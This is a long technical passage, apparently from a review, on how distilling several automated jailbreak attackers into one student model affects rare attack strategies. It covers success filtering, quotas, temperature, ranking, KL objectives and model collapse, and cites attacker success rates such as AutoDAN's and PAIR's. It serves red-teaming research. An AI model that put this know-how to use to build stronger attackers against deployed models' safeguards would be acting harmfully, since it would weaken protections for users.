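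Filtering also shifts the mix of goals toward easier ones. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift in mathematics in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. When older models generated their own training data and kept only correct solutions, hard problems made up a smaller share of the filtered data than of the original data. If teachers use a rare strategy mainly on difficult goals, filtering will make that strategy scarcer too.

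Each of these success rates is specific to one target model. Liang and colleagues reprint results for two attackers on models from 2023. AutoDAN, a genetic search, succeeded on none of the goals against Llama 2 13B and on 93% against Mistral 7B. PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded on 15% against Llama and 61% against Mistral. If both attackers made the same number of attempts at these rates, a filter that kept only attacks that worked on Llama would keep only PAIR's. If it used Mistral instead, 60% of the attacks it kept would be AutoDAN's.

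### What equal quotas protect

A developer can require the same number of successful attacks from each teacher. If two teachers succeed 50% of the time and a third succeeds 5% of the time, the weak teacher supplies 4.8% of the successes after equal numbers of attempts. A quota of 200 successes each raises the weak teacher's share to one third, but the developer has to run about 4,000 attempts with it and 400 with each of the others.

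Such a quota barely helps a strategy that is rare within a single teacher's attacks. In the running example, only the third teacher uses C, in 6% of its attempts, and its other attacks succeed as often as the other teachers' do. With the quota, C makes up 0.63% of that teacher's 200 successes and 0.21% of the whole training set, compared with 0.20% without it. The chance that the training set contains no examples of C falls from 29% to 28%.

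Quotas for each target, which Liang and colleagues also used, can help more. Suppose the developer adds a hardened target on which A and B succeed 1% of the time and C still succeeds 5% of the time. C makes up 9% of the successes on this target. But if both targets get the same number of attempts, 98% of all successes come from the easier one, and C's overall share is 0.4%. If half of the training set comes from each target instead, C's share is nearly 5%.

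### Low temperature and truncated sampling

Rare strategies can also disappear while the teachers generate attacks. When a teacher is a language model, the developer chooses how to sample from its next-token probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so temperatures below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens.

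Suppose again that the opening word decides the strategy, so the third teacher's probabilities of 94% for A and 6% for C apply to two words. The teacher then uses C 3.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, and 0.4% of the time at 0.5. With a top-p of 0.9, C never appears because the more likely word reaches the limit alone. In practice, a strategy seldom depends on a single word, which makes the loss harder to predict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature and very small values of top-p or top-k as settings that remove rare events from generated data.

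Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured the effect of sampling temperature in a single round of distillation. They used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters as the source, trained a smaller teacher on its text, and then trained still smaller students on ten million texts from the teacher, sampled at a different temperature for each student. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 made the student's texts much more typical of the source, raising the average log-probability that the source assigned to them from −4.52 to −0.79. The student also covered the source less well, as the average log-probability that it assigned to the source's texts fell from −4.05 to −4.35. This second figure is an average over all texts, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on rare kinds.

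### Ranking and removing duplicates

Ranking attacks and keeping only the best can be much stricter than filtering. Suppose the developer tries each attack on four targets, the success rates are those in the table, and outcomes are independent. If the developer keeps every attack that succeeds at least once, C makes up 0.4% of the data. If the developer keeps only attacks that succeed on all four, C's share is about 2 in a million. Real outcomes are correlated, because a good prompt tends to work on several targets, so the actual loss would be smaller.

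In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used ranking to build a reusable safety benchmark. Despite the title, they distilled attacks into a fixed list of prompts and did not train a student. For the single-turn version, they ran four attackers on 200 goals against four small development models from 2023 and 2024, then selected 500 of the resulting prompts and tested them on ten other models.

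They compared random selection with three other rules. RankBySuccess picks the prompts that succeeded on the most development models. BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn and picks the prompt that succeeded on the most models not yet broken on that goal. CombinedSelection first takes the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining places by overall rank.

| Selection rule | Attack success rate | Goals included | Goals with at least one success |
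|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

The first and last columns of figures are averages over the ten tested models. Compared with random prompts, RankBySuccess raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, but the average model failed on no more goals. CombinedSelection, which reserves a place for every goal, fixed most of this problem. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower than that of RankBySuccess, but the share of goals on which it exposed failures was 14 points higher. Ranking did less harm in a second version with multi-turn attacks, where the share of goals included fell only from 90.5% to 89.5% and the share with at least one success rose from 59.5% to 76.1%.

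These measures count goals rather than strategies. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts chosen by RankBySuccess were fairly evenly spread over the four attackers, but they did not count the strategies within each. The range of strategies had also narrowed somewhat before selection. Zhang and colleagues used only the five most effective of one attacker's 40 persuasion techniques. Another attacker discovers strategies as it runs, and they cut its search from 750 epochs to about 300 because it was finding few new ones by then. This saved a lot of computation, but strategies found late in such a search are probably among the rarer ones.

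Deduplication, the removal of near-copies, can raise the share of rare strategies. Suppose a set of 600 attacks contains 540 uses of strategy A, 48 of B and 12 of C. If the uses of A are slight variations on 60 texts and the other attacks are all different, deduplication leaves 120 attacks and raises C's share from 2% to 10%.

Deduplication can also remove rare strategies if the similarity measure mainly reflects the attack's goal, as embeddings did in the comparison by Song and colleagues. At the average similarities they found, discarding one of any two attacks with a similarity above 0.6 would tend to leave one attack per goal, or about 60 from a set with ten attacks on each of 60 goals. If chance decides which attacks remain, strategy C keeps its 2% share on average but has a 30% chance of being absent.

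### The case for filtering

Training on every attempt can fill the student's data with failures. In three earlier runs that Tava reanalysed, 28,012 of 110,312 valid attacks succeeded, so an unfiltered training set would have contained about three failures for every success. Filtering also improves the examples of each strategy, for instance by removing clumsy role play and keeping the versions that work. The formula above ignores this benefit because it treats each strategy's success rate as fixed.

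Prompts that succeed on one set of target models can also succeed on others. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, 10 of the 13 models were more vulnerable to the RankBySuccess prompts than the development models were on average. Removing both Llama models from the development set barely changed the success rate on a larger Llama model (93.8% to 93.6%). But only 7% of the prompts succeeded on a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breakers. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the discarded prompts would have done better on that model.

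Filtering saves more of the test budget when the failing strategies are common. In the running example, a student that perfectly copies the unfiltered pool succeeds 49.1% of the time, and one that perfectly copies the filtered data succeeds 49.9%. The gain is tiny because C made up only 2% of the attacks. If a strategy with a 5% success rate made up 60% of the attempts and the rest succeeded half the time, filtering would raise the student's success rate from 23% to 44%. A developer therefore has good reason to cut back on common strategies that usually fail, but saves very little by removing rare ones.

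### Repeated training on generated data

The losses can build up if students generate the training data for later students. Shumailov and colleagues studied this process, which they called model collapse, in a language model that was small and old by 2024 standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Later models predicted real text less well and produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability. The decline was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original data. The experiment does not isolate the effect of repeated sampling, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so also excludes rare text.

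Chance alone eliminates C slowly. If every student copies its training data perfectly, C's expected share stays at 2%, but its actual share drifts and can't recover once it reaches zero. With 600 examples per round and no filtering, C has roughly a 1 in 8 chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution, which here means hundreds of rounds. Filtering on success reduces C's share much faster. If the success rates stay the same, a second filtered round cuts it from 0.2% to 0.02%.

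Much of the later debate concerns mixing in original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors stop growing if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original. Schaeffer and colleagues agreed that this prevents a catastrophic decline, but they still expected models to lose some rare data and said it was unclear how much or how quickly. The results on accumulating data concern average error, which can stay stable while rare outputs disappear.

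In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved for a simple statistical model that diversity shrinks to zero if every round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed ideal, even when all earlier data stay in the training set. Always using the same target model to filter attacks could similarly reduce their diversity.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on a mixture of new real images and generated ones, some of which they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A count of role-play attacks could likewise hold steady while the most characteristic ones become scarce.

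One round of distillation has no such feedback because the training data come straight from the teachers. Chance can remove a strategy only once, and the developer can collect more examples as long as the teachers are still available. The results on repeated training are relevant when a student serves as a teacher, or when the teachers learned from one another's attacks. But Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling: too little model capacity and an imperfect learning procedure. Both can affect the first student even when it has plenty of examples.

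## What does the training objective do to rare strategies?

A student trained on many examples of a rare strategy may still hardly use it. The training objective determines how heavily each mistake is penalized, and some objectives penalize dropping a rare strategy very little.

Most distillation objectives are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and depends on their order. If the pooled teachers use strategy s with share qₛ and the student uses it with share πₛ, the forward KL divergence is

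Σₛ qₛ ln(qₛ / πₛ),

and the reverse KL divergence is

Σₛ πₛ ln(πₛ / qₛ).

Forward and reverse KL are both zero if the student's shares match the teachers' exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each strategy by the teachers' share, so it penalizes the student most heavily for avoiding strategies the teachers use. Reverse KL weights each strategy by the student's own share. A strategy the student never uses therefore adds nothing to the sum, and the heaviest penalty is for using strategies the teachers avoid.

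Fine-tuning on the teachers' text minimises forward KL, because the expected loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the distribution that supplied the text, and training can't change that entropy (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025, *Retaining by Doing*). *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that reverse KL requires the teachers' probabilities, so a developer who has only their text cannot choose it. Most distilled red-teamers are therefore probably trained to minimise forward KL.

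### A student with two options

Suppose the invented pool is again 90% A, 8% B and 2% C, and the student must either always use A or use all three strategies equally often.

| | Always A | A, B and C equally |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.72 |
| Reverse KL | 0.11 | 1.08 |

Forward KL is infinite for the student that always uses A, because that student gives zero probability to other strategies that the teachers use. It is therefore lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though that student would use C almost 17 times as often as its teachers. Reverse KL is lower for the student that always uses A.

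Forward KL is usually described as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. *KDFP* (2026) still repeats this account for language models, in which forward KL produces students whose output is diverse but possibly nonsensical, and reverse KL produces students whose output is accurate but may lack diversity.

The infinite penalty gives rare strategies limited protection, because a language model normally gives every text some probability and so doesn't incur it. If a student uses C in 0.2% of its attacks and keeps A and B in their original ratio, the forward KL is only 0.028. The reverse KL is 0.014, and it would rise only to 0.020 if the student lost C completely.

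### Without the restriction

If the student can choose any shares, it does best under either objective by copying the pool exactly. Wu, Tao and colleagues proved this for next-token probabilities in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), and concluded that covering and seeking do not occur in language-model distillation. The textbook illustration of covering and seeking fits a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, so the curve has to sit on one peak or stretch across them all. A language model's next-token distribution can have any shape. In their toy simulations, the student matched the teacher's distribution within 200 passes over the data under both objectives.

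Rare strategies can therefore disappear only if something keeps the student from reaching this optimum. One possibility is finite data. If the training set has no examples of C, minimizing forward KL on that set does not train the student to use C. The other possibilities are limited capacity and incomplete training. Wu and colleagues trained their own language models, which are now very dated, for only 10 or 20 passes.

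Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, object that the shared optimum has little practical importance, because a small student can seldom match a much larger teacher. Consistent with this, Zucchet and Linderman proved that the two objectives give nearly the same updates when student and teacher are close, so the choice of objective matters only when they differ substantially. They also built a small model in which a single layer of weights produces next-token probabilities for multiple contexts. The student's entropy matched the teacher's under either objective when there were few contexts, but the objectives gave different results when there were more contexts than the layer could fit.

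### What a limited student averages

Even a small language model can represent a 90/8/2 choice, but learning which strategy to use for which goal is harder. Suppose the teachers use C in 20% of attacks on a tenth of the goals, as in the earlier case, but in 0.01% of attacks on the rest instead of never. A student that can't tell the two groups of goals apart has to use C equally often on every goal.

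Forward KL is lowest when the student matches the arithmetic mean of the teachers' shares, so the student uses C 2% of the time on every goal and its overall retention is 1. Reverse KL is lowest at a geometric mean, which the many tiny shares pull down, so the student uses C in 0.02% of attacks and its overall retention is about 0.01.

Having several teachers can cause the same problem even if the student has unlimited capacity. A developer might compute the mismatch with each teacher separately and average the results. With forward KL, this is equivalent to training on the pool. With reverse KL, the best student is again a geometric average. In the running example, only the second teacher uses B and only the third uses C. If the other teachers' rates are set to 0.01% instead of zero, the student uses B 0.15% of the time and C 0.09%, compared with 8% and 2% in the pool. If those rates are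 exactly zero, the student uses neither strategy. At 0.01%, the student retains a smaller share of B than of C, even though B was more common in the pool.

Reverse KL against the pool itself avoids this averaging problem, but at every token the developer has to weight each teacher's next-token probabilities by how likely that teacher was to have written the attack so far. With a plain average, teachers that would never have started a C attack still influence how the student continues it.

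### What happens before training finishes

Wu and colleagues found that, early in training, forward KL fits the teacher's most likely tokens first and reverse KL fits the unlikely ones first. Even so, reverse KL often isn't better for rare strategies, and the gradients show why.

A model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If we treat strategies as the options, the gradient for strategy s under forward KL is

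πₛ − qₛ,

and under reverse KL it is

πₛ (ln(πₛ / qₛ) − R),

where R is the current value of the reverse KL. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. The table shows the resulting push on C's logit. The first student uses all three strategies equally, and the other two keep A and B in the pool's proportion.

| Student's share of C | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
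|---|---|---|
| 33% | down, 0.31 | down, 0.58 |
| 0.2% | up, 0.018 | up, 0.0046 |
| 0.02% | up, 0.020 | up, 0.0009 |

Reverse KL quickly reduces a rare strategy that the student overuses. If the student underuses the strategy, reverse KL's upward push weakens as the strategy's share shrinks, because the push is multiplied by that share. Forward KL keeps pushing at nearly full strength. *ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues) found the same pattern for tokens, with forward KL raising those the student underestimates and reverse KL suppressing those it overestimates. The base model's habits therefore matter. A student that starts with almost no use of C needs forward KL, while one that starts with too much C soon loses the excess under either objective.

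Luong and colleagues identified another effect of reverse KL. Suppose a student uses A 90% of the time, matching the teacher, but uses B too often (9.8%) and C too rarely (0.2%). Forward KL leaves A's logit unchanged, lowering B's and raising C's by the same amount. Reverse KL also raises A's logit, by about three times as much as C's. It weights the mismatch among the less likely options by their total share, so the student can reduce the loss by using A more without correcting the proportions of B and C.

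The predicted overconfidence appeared in their instruction-following experiments. Students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than their teacher's, while those trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, was 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.755 with forward KL. Self-BLEU was almost the same for both (0.34 and 0.35), so how much diversity appears to be lost depends on the measure.

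Developers still have reasons to prefer reverse KL when they can use it. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, average overlap with reference answers was 27.3 out of 100 for reverse KL and 25.7 for forward KL. The difference was larger on a Llama 3.2 pair from 2024, at 26.7 and 22.9. Luong and colleagues then changed reverse KL so that mismatch among the less likely tokens counts at a fixed weight, however confident the student is. This raised overlap on the Qwen3 pair to 27.7. In the diversity comparison, it raised Distinct-2 from 0.601 to 0.622, closing only about a seventh of the gap to forward KL.

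### Strategies that only the base model knows

The idea that forward KL covers modes better than reverse KL can also fail when the student has several modes from the start. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that had to learn a new peak without losing an old one. Forward KL did slightly better when the model was a single bell curve. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two bell curves, the model kept the old peak largely intact under reverse KL but lost 0.12 of the overlap under forward KL.

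The forward-KL data in this simulation came only from the new peak, so the simulation doesn't show that forward KL loses strategies that are rare but present in the training set. For attackers, the closest equivalent to the old peak is a strategy that the base model already uses but the training set lacks. Fine-tuning on teacher text could erode that strategy, and reverse KL might preserve it for longer.

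The direction of KL predicts even less when training also includes a reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the reward and the strength of the KL penalty largely determine how many modes the optimal model has. Under common settings, even perfect optimisation would produce a narrow model.

### Sharpening

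Forward KL preserves the shares only of the distribution that supplies the examples. If a developer makes that distribution more concentrated, a perfect student will copy the concentration. The simplest form of this sharpening raises every share to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. Squaring the pool's shares gives 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which become 99.2% A, 0.8% B and 0.05% C, so C's retention is about 0.02.

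A temperature of 0.5 would have exactly this effect if it acted on whole strategies. If the developer sampled from the teachers at this temperature, and then sampled at the same temperature from a student that had copied the result perfectly, C would appear about once in four million attacks.

In practice, temperature acts on tokens, so its effect depends on how each strategy's probability is spread across possible texts. For example, if the first word determines the strategy and each strategy has only one possible first word, a temperature of 0.5 reduces C's share to 0.05%, as above. If C has 20 equally likely first words and A and B still have one each, C's share falls to about 0.002%. If instead A has 90 equally likely first words and B and C have one each, C's share rises slightly, to 2.5%.

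Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that sampling each token at a low temperature also differs from sharpening the probabilities of complete texts. At a temperature of 0.5, token-by-token sampling weights each token by the square of the combined probability of everything that could follow it, while sharpening complete texts squares each text's probability before adding the results. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling, which token-by-token sampling does at every token and sharpening complete texts does only once.

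Sharpening complete texts doesn't square the strategies' shares either. Suppose A's 90% is spread equally over 900 texts, B's 8% over 80 and C's 2% over two. Each C text is ten times as likely as any A or B text, so squaring the texts' probabilities would raise C's share to 17%. A rare strategy could therefore gain from this sharpening if the teachers always express it in nearly the same words, but it would lose if they word it in many ways.

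Cha and Cho first demonstrated the effect of sharpening on distillation with a mixture of eight bell-shaped clusters. They fitted a teacher with four components, whose weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.33. They then raised these weights to the power of 100, which left almost all the probability on the component with the largest weight, and trained a one-component student on samples from the sharpened teacher. For comparison, they trained an identical student on the original data.

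Each student's precision is the average log-probability that the original distribution gives to the student's samples, and its recall is the average log-probability that the student gives to the original samples. The direct student had a recall of −2.64 but a precision of −20.26, because most of its samples fell in the empty space between the clusters. The distilled student had a precision of −0.70 and a recall of −42.45. Both students minimised forward KL, so the distilled student's loss of coverage came from the sharpened teacher and not from the direction of the divergence.

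Their language-model experiment also helps to separate the effect of sharpening from that of distillation itself. Training a student on text from an intermediate teacher sampled at a temperature of 1, rather than directly on the source model's text, lowered its recall by only 0.03. Sampling the teacher at 0.8 instead lowered recall by another 0.30, so sharpening accounted for about nine-tenths of the total loss, although these averages provide little information about the tail.

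### When the student supplies the text

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote, usually uses reverse KL. Students trained this way often have low entropy, and either the objective or training on the student's own text could be the cause. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two separately. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, using forward or reverse KL on text from the student or the teacher.

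Students trained with forward KL had higher entropy than those trained with reverse KL, for every teacher and both sources of text. On-policy text also raised entropy, by a third to a half as much. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore came from reverse KL. Each condition had only one training run, but the direction was the same for all three teachers.

They also proved an exact relation for forward KL. Once training has settled, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining forward KL. A student that can't match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher, on average.

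A student can have extra uncertainty without keeping rare strategies. Zucchet and Linderman interpret this uncertainty as probability leaking to text that the data would not contain. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that covering every training text forces a model to give some probability to texts it has never seen. If 1% of the probability at each token went to words the teacher would never write, about 87% of 200-token attacks would contain at least one such word. The developer could make these words less frequent by sampling from the student at a lower temperature, but this would risk removing rare strategies. Forward KL can therefore lead to a loss of rare strategies after training.

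The student's text also determines which attacks it trains on. If the student uses C 0.2% of the time, 10,000 of its own attacks include about 20 that use C, compared with about 200 in 10,000 from the pool. The teacher can still correct the student's choice of opening if the loss covers the whole vocabulary, because the loss then includes the probability of C's opening word for every attack. Some developers save computation by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student chose. C's opening word would then enter the loss directly only about 20 times in 10,000.

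A common compromise is to compare the two models' probabilities only on the teacher's k most likely tokens. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found a flaw in the version that rescales each model's probabilities for these tokens to add up to one. The loss then does not depend on the total probability of all other tokens, which they call the tail. When they distilled a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model into an older model of the same size with k = 16, the student's tail probability grew to about 0.6, and its accuracy on a mathematics test was 68.8%.

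Their method adds one extra category that holds the combined probability of all tokens outside the top k. Training matches the student's probability for this category to the teacher's, which kept it close to zero and raised accuracy to 77.9%. In another model pair, average accuracy was highest at k = 32 and only 0.4 percentage points lower at k = 2.

Two named tokens and a combined remainder are almost enough for mathematics, then, but they might not be for attack strategies. If A, B and C each had one opening word, the loss with k = 2 would track the openings for A and B individually and put C's in the remainder with every other unlikely word. Training would match the remainder's total probability, but the loss would not distinguish C's opening from a typing error. Huang and Wei show that their loss differs from full reverse KL by exactly this unmeasured mismatch within the remainder. The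 mismatch is small when the remainder is small, but a rare strategy may be part of that remainder.

Other objectives vary with the teacher's uncertainty. Huang and Wei describe *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) as adding forward KL at high-entropy tokens. This would strengthen the push towards underused options at those tokens. However, a 90/8/2 choice has only about a third of the maximum entropy, so whether the rule would apply to it depends on the threshold.

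### Rare tokens and rare strategies

Most of these experiments measured tokens, and a rare strategy doesn't have to contain rare tokens. An attack that uses C may begin with an unlikely word and continue with words that are all highly likely given that beginning. Conversely, an ordinary role-play attack may contain an unusual name, and suppressing unlikely tokens could remove the name without affecting the strategy.

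Results on tokens apply most directly when one word decides the strategy. The gradients above then also hold for the strategy, apart from the effect of shared weights. These results apply less well when the decision takes several steps. If C depends on three choices in a row and the student gives each one half the teacher's probability, C's retention is 0.125, although no single error looks severe. If C can be reached in three equally common ways and the student loses one, retention is still 0.67.

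*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect difficulty with such sequences. A model can learn to produce one text by making a single token likely at each position, but to produce many texts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the texts diverge. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, but a student that copies a pool of attackers has to learn the same kind of coordination.

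The average token loss is also a poor guide to whether the student has succeeded. If the student that uses C in 0.2% of its attacks otherwise matches its teachers perfectly, its forward KL is 0.028. In a 200-token attack, that is 0.00014 per token, which is too small to appear in a loss reported to three decimal places. The loss alone could guarantee a retention of at least 0.5 for C only if the mismatch were below about 0.00002 per token.

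Attack-writing also differs from mathematics and instruction-following in what counts as an error. A student model that stops producing an unlikely continuation in mathematics often becomes more accurate, because many unlikely continuations are mistakes. For an attacker, an unlikely opening may be a mistake or the start of the only strategy that works on a particular target. The entropy and Distinct-2 results don't distinguish mistakes from rare strategies, because none of these experiments labelled strategies.

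## What happened when ensembles were distilled in other fields?

Researchers have compressed groups of models into single ones since at least 2006, mostly so that classifiers need less computing power to run. Several have reported that the compressed model loses the group's diversity, meaning the models' disagreement about the right answer. That is different from variety in what a model generates, so these results are not direct evidence about distilled attackers. Work on translation, robot control and language models with several teachers is closer to their case.

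### What the average leaves out

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often copies of one network that started from different random weights. For an image x, each member m gives label y a probability pₘ(y | x), and the ensemble predicts the average. This is usually more accurate than any one member, but running M networks takes M times the computation. Ordinary ensemble distillation trains a single student to match the average by minimising

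KL( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x) ‖ π(y | x) ),

which is the forward KL divergence with the ensemble's average as the target.

Different ensembles can have the same average. Suppose two networks have to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

| | First network (cat/dog) | Second network (cat/dog) | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 |
| Opposed | 95/5 | 5/95 | 50/50 | 0.49 |

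Disagreement here is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If two networks both predict 50/50, the photograph is probably ambiguous. If each confidently predicts a different class, they were probably trained on too few photographs of that kind. The average is 50/50 in both cases, so a student trained on it can't distinguish them.

### Attempts to preserve disagreement

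*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trained a student to predict how the ensemble members' answers are spread. The student, called a Prior Network, outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. This distribution can concentrate near 50/50 for the unsure pair and near the two extremes for the opposed pair. Training raises the likelihood it gives to each member's prediction.

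They distilled 100 networks on each of three image datasets. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The last column is the chance that a model is more uncertain about a random image from an unfamiliar dataset than about a random familiar one. Uncertainty is measured by disagreement for models that provide it.

| | Classification error | Detection of unfamiliar images |
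|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble | 26.3% | 88.4% |
| Student trained on the average | 28.0% | 73.8% |
| Prior Network student | 27.9% | 83.8% |

The student trained on the average and the Prior Network both kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, but only the Prior Network kept most of the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar images. Averaging caused only part of the loss. When Malinin and colleagues added images from another dataset to the distillation data, detection rose to 80.6% for the student trained on the average and to 86.5% for the Prior Network.

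On unfamiliar images, the Prior Network was more uncertain than the ensemble it imitated. This may be because the members' predictions formed several clusters or a crescent, shapes that the network's Dirichlet distribution can't represent well.

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) avoided choosing a distribution by giving the student a shared body and, for each member of the ensemble, a separate output section, or head, trained to imitate that member. For a 50-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten kinds of object, the student had 29% of the ensemble's parameters. Its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 89.3% for a student trained on the ensemble's average output and 92.3% for the ensemble. However, disagreement among the heads averaged 0.0074, only 7% of the ensemble's 0.1055.

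Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for such losses in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*. Large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the members of an ensemble give nearly identical answers on them. Distillation usually reuses those images, so the student sees little of the ensemble's disagreement. Nam and colleagues therefore changed each image slightly, in a direction that shifts the output of a randomly chosen member, and trained the student on all the members' answers to the changed image.

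The test on CIFAR-100 used four teachers and a student whose four subnetworks share most of their weights. The student's score was the estimated number of independently trained networks needed to perform as well. It rose from 1.6 without the changes to 3.3 with them, while random noise lowered it to 1.4. The changes also had to leave the teachers reasonably accurate. On CIFAR-10, changes designed to make a teacher wrong reduced the student's accuracy from 94.0% to 93.3%.

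A follow-up paper, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022), looked for images on which the teachers disagreed but the student's subnetworks still agreed. It also averaged the subnetworks' weights into a single network after training. With four teachers on CIFAR-100, the new choice of images cut the average negative log-probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.79, while the 2021 method cut it only to 0.96. The final student has only one set of outputs, so it can't represent disagreement, but its probabilities are more reliable.

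These experiments are old and used small image classifiers, but the problem is still being researched. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) still describes training on the average as ineffective for preserving uncertainty, and presents ensembles of students as a remedy. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues instead trained one student to predict a range of probabilities for each label, which might run from 5% to 95% for the opposed pair.

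### Two attackers with opposite preferences

The same example can be restated with attackers in place of the two networks and strategies in place of the labels. One attacker uses role play 95% of the time and hypothetical framing 5% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The pooled teachers use each strategy half the time. A student that matches this average does the same, so its retention is 1 for both.

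The student would have had the same target if each teacher had used both strategies equally often. As with the photographs, matching the average erases the difference between these cases. But a classifier's average reflects uncertainty about which label is correct, whereas the average of several attackers is the distribution the developer wants to draw attacks from. It includes every strategy that any teacher uses, so a student that matches it loses only the information about which teacher produced each attack.

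That loss can even make a small test more varied. If a developer picks one of the two teachers at random and draws ten attacks from it, the chance of seeing both strategies is 40%. With ten attacks from the student, the chance is 99.8%. But the developer can no longer run one teacher by itself. In the running example, if the student has no teacher labels, the developer has no direct way to raise strategy C from the pool's 2% to the third teacher's 6%.

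Hydra's 93% loss of disagreement therefore doesn't imply a similar loss of strategies. If a developer built an attacker with one head per teacher, and every head learned the pool's average mix of strategies instead of its own teacher's mix, disagreement between heads would be zero. Attacks drawn from the heads would still contain every strategy in the right proportion. Predicting a range of probabilities also wouldn't help an attacker much, since a range doesn't determine how often to use a strategy.

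The finding about training inputs is more relevant. If the teachers all use role play on nearly every training goal, the student trains on few goals where they differ. Nam and colleagues changed images by a tiny amount in a chosen direction. A developer can't do that with a written goal, but can run the teachers on more goals and check where their strategies differ.

This assumes that the student matches the average, which is much easier for a classifier with 100 labels than for an attacker that can write countless texts. Experiments on models that generate text or behaviour are therefore better evidence of what a student loses.

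### Translation and the single best answer

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compared two ways of compressing translation models of a type that is now obsolete. Word-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at each position in a human translation. Sequence-level distillation should in principle match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations, but there are too many possible translations to sum over. Kim and Rush instead trained the student on one translation per source sentence, the best that beam search could find using the teacher.

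The table gives their results for English-to-German translation, where each model always chose its most likely next word. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts each word of a human translation, so lower is better. The last column is the average probability a model gives to its own translation.

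| | BLEU | Perplexity | Probability of chosen translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student without distillation | 14.7 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 22.7 | 16.9% |
| Student, both | 18.7 | 10.9 | 4.1% |

The sequence-level student produced better translations than its teacher under this decoding method, but it was 13 times as concentrated on a single output and much worse at predicting what human translators wrote. Word-level distillation with the same teacher caused almost no concentration. The narrowing therefore came from replacing the teacher's distribution with one text, not from distillation itself. Combining the two methods kept nearly all of the BLEU gain with about a quarter of the concentration, but perplexity was still higher than without distillation.

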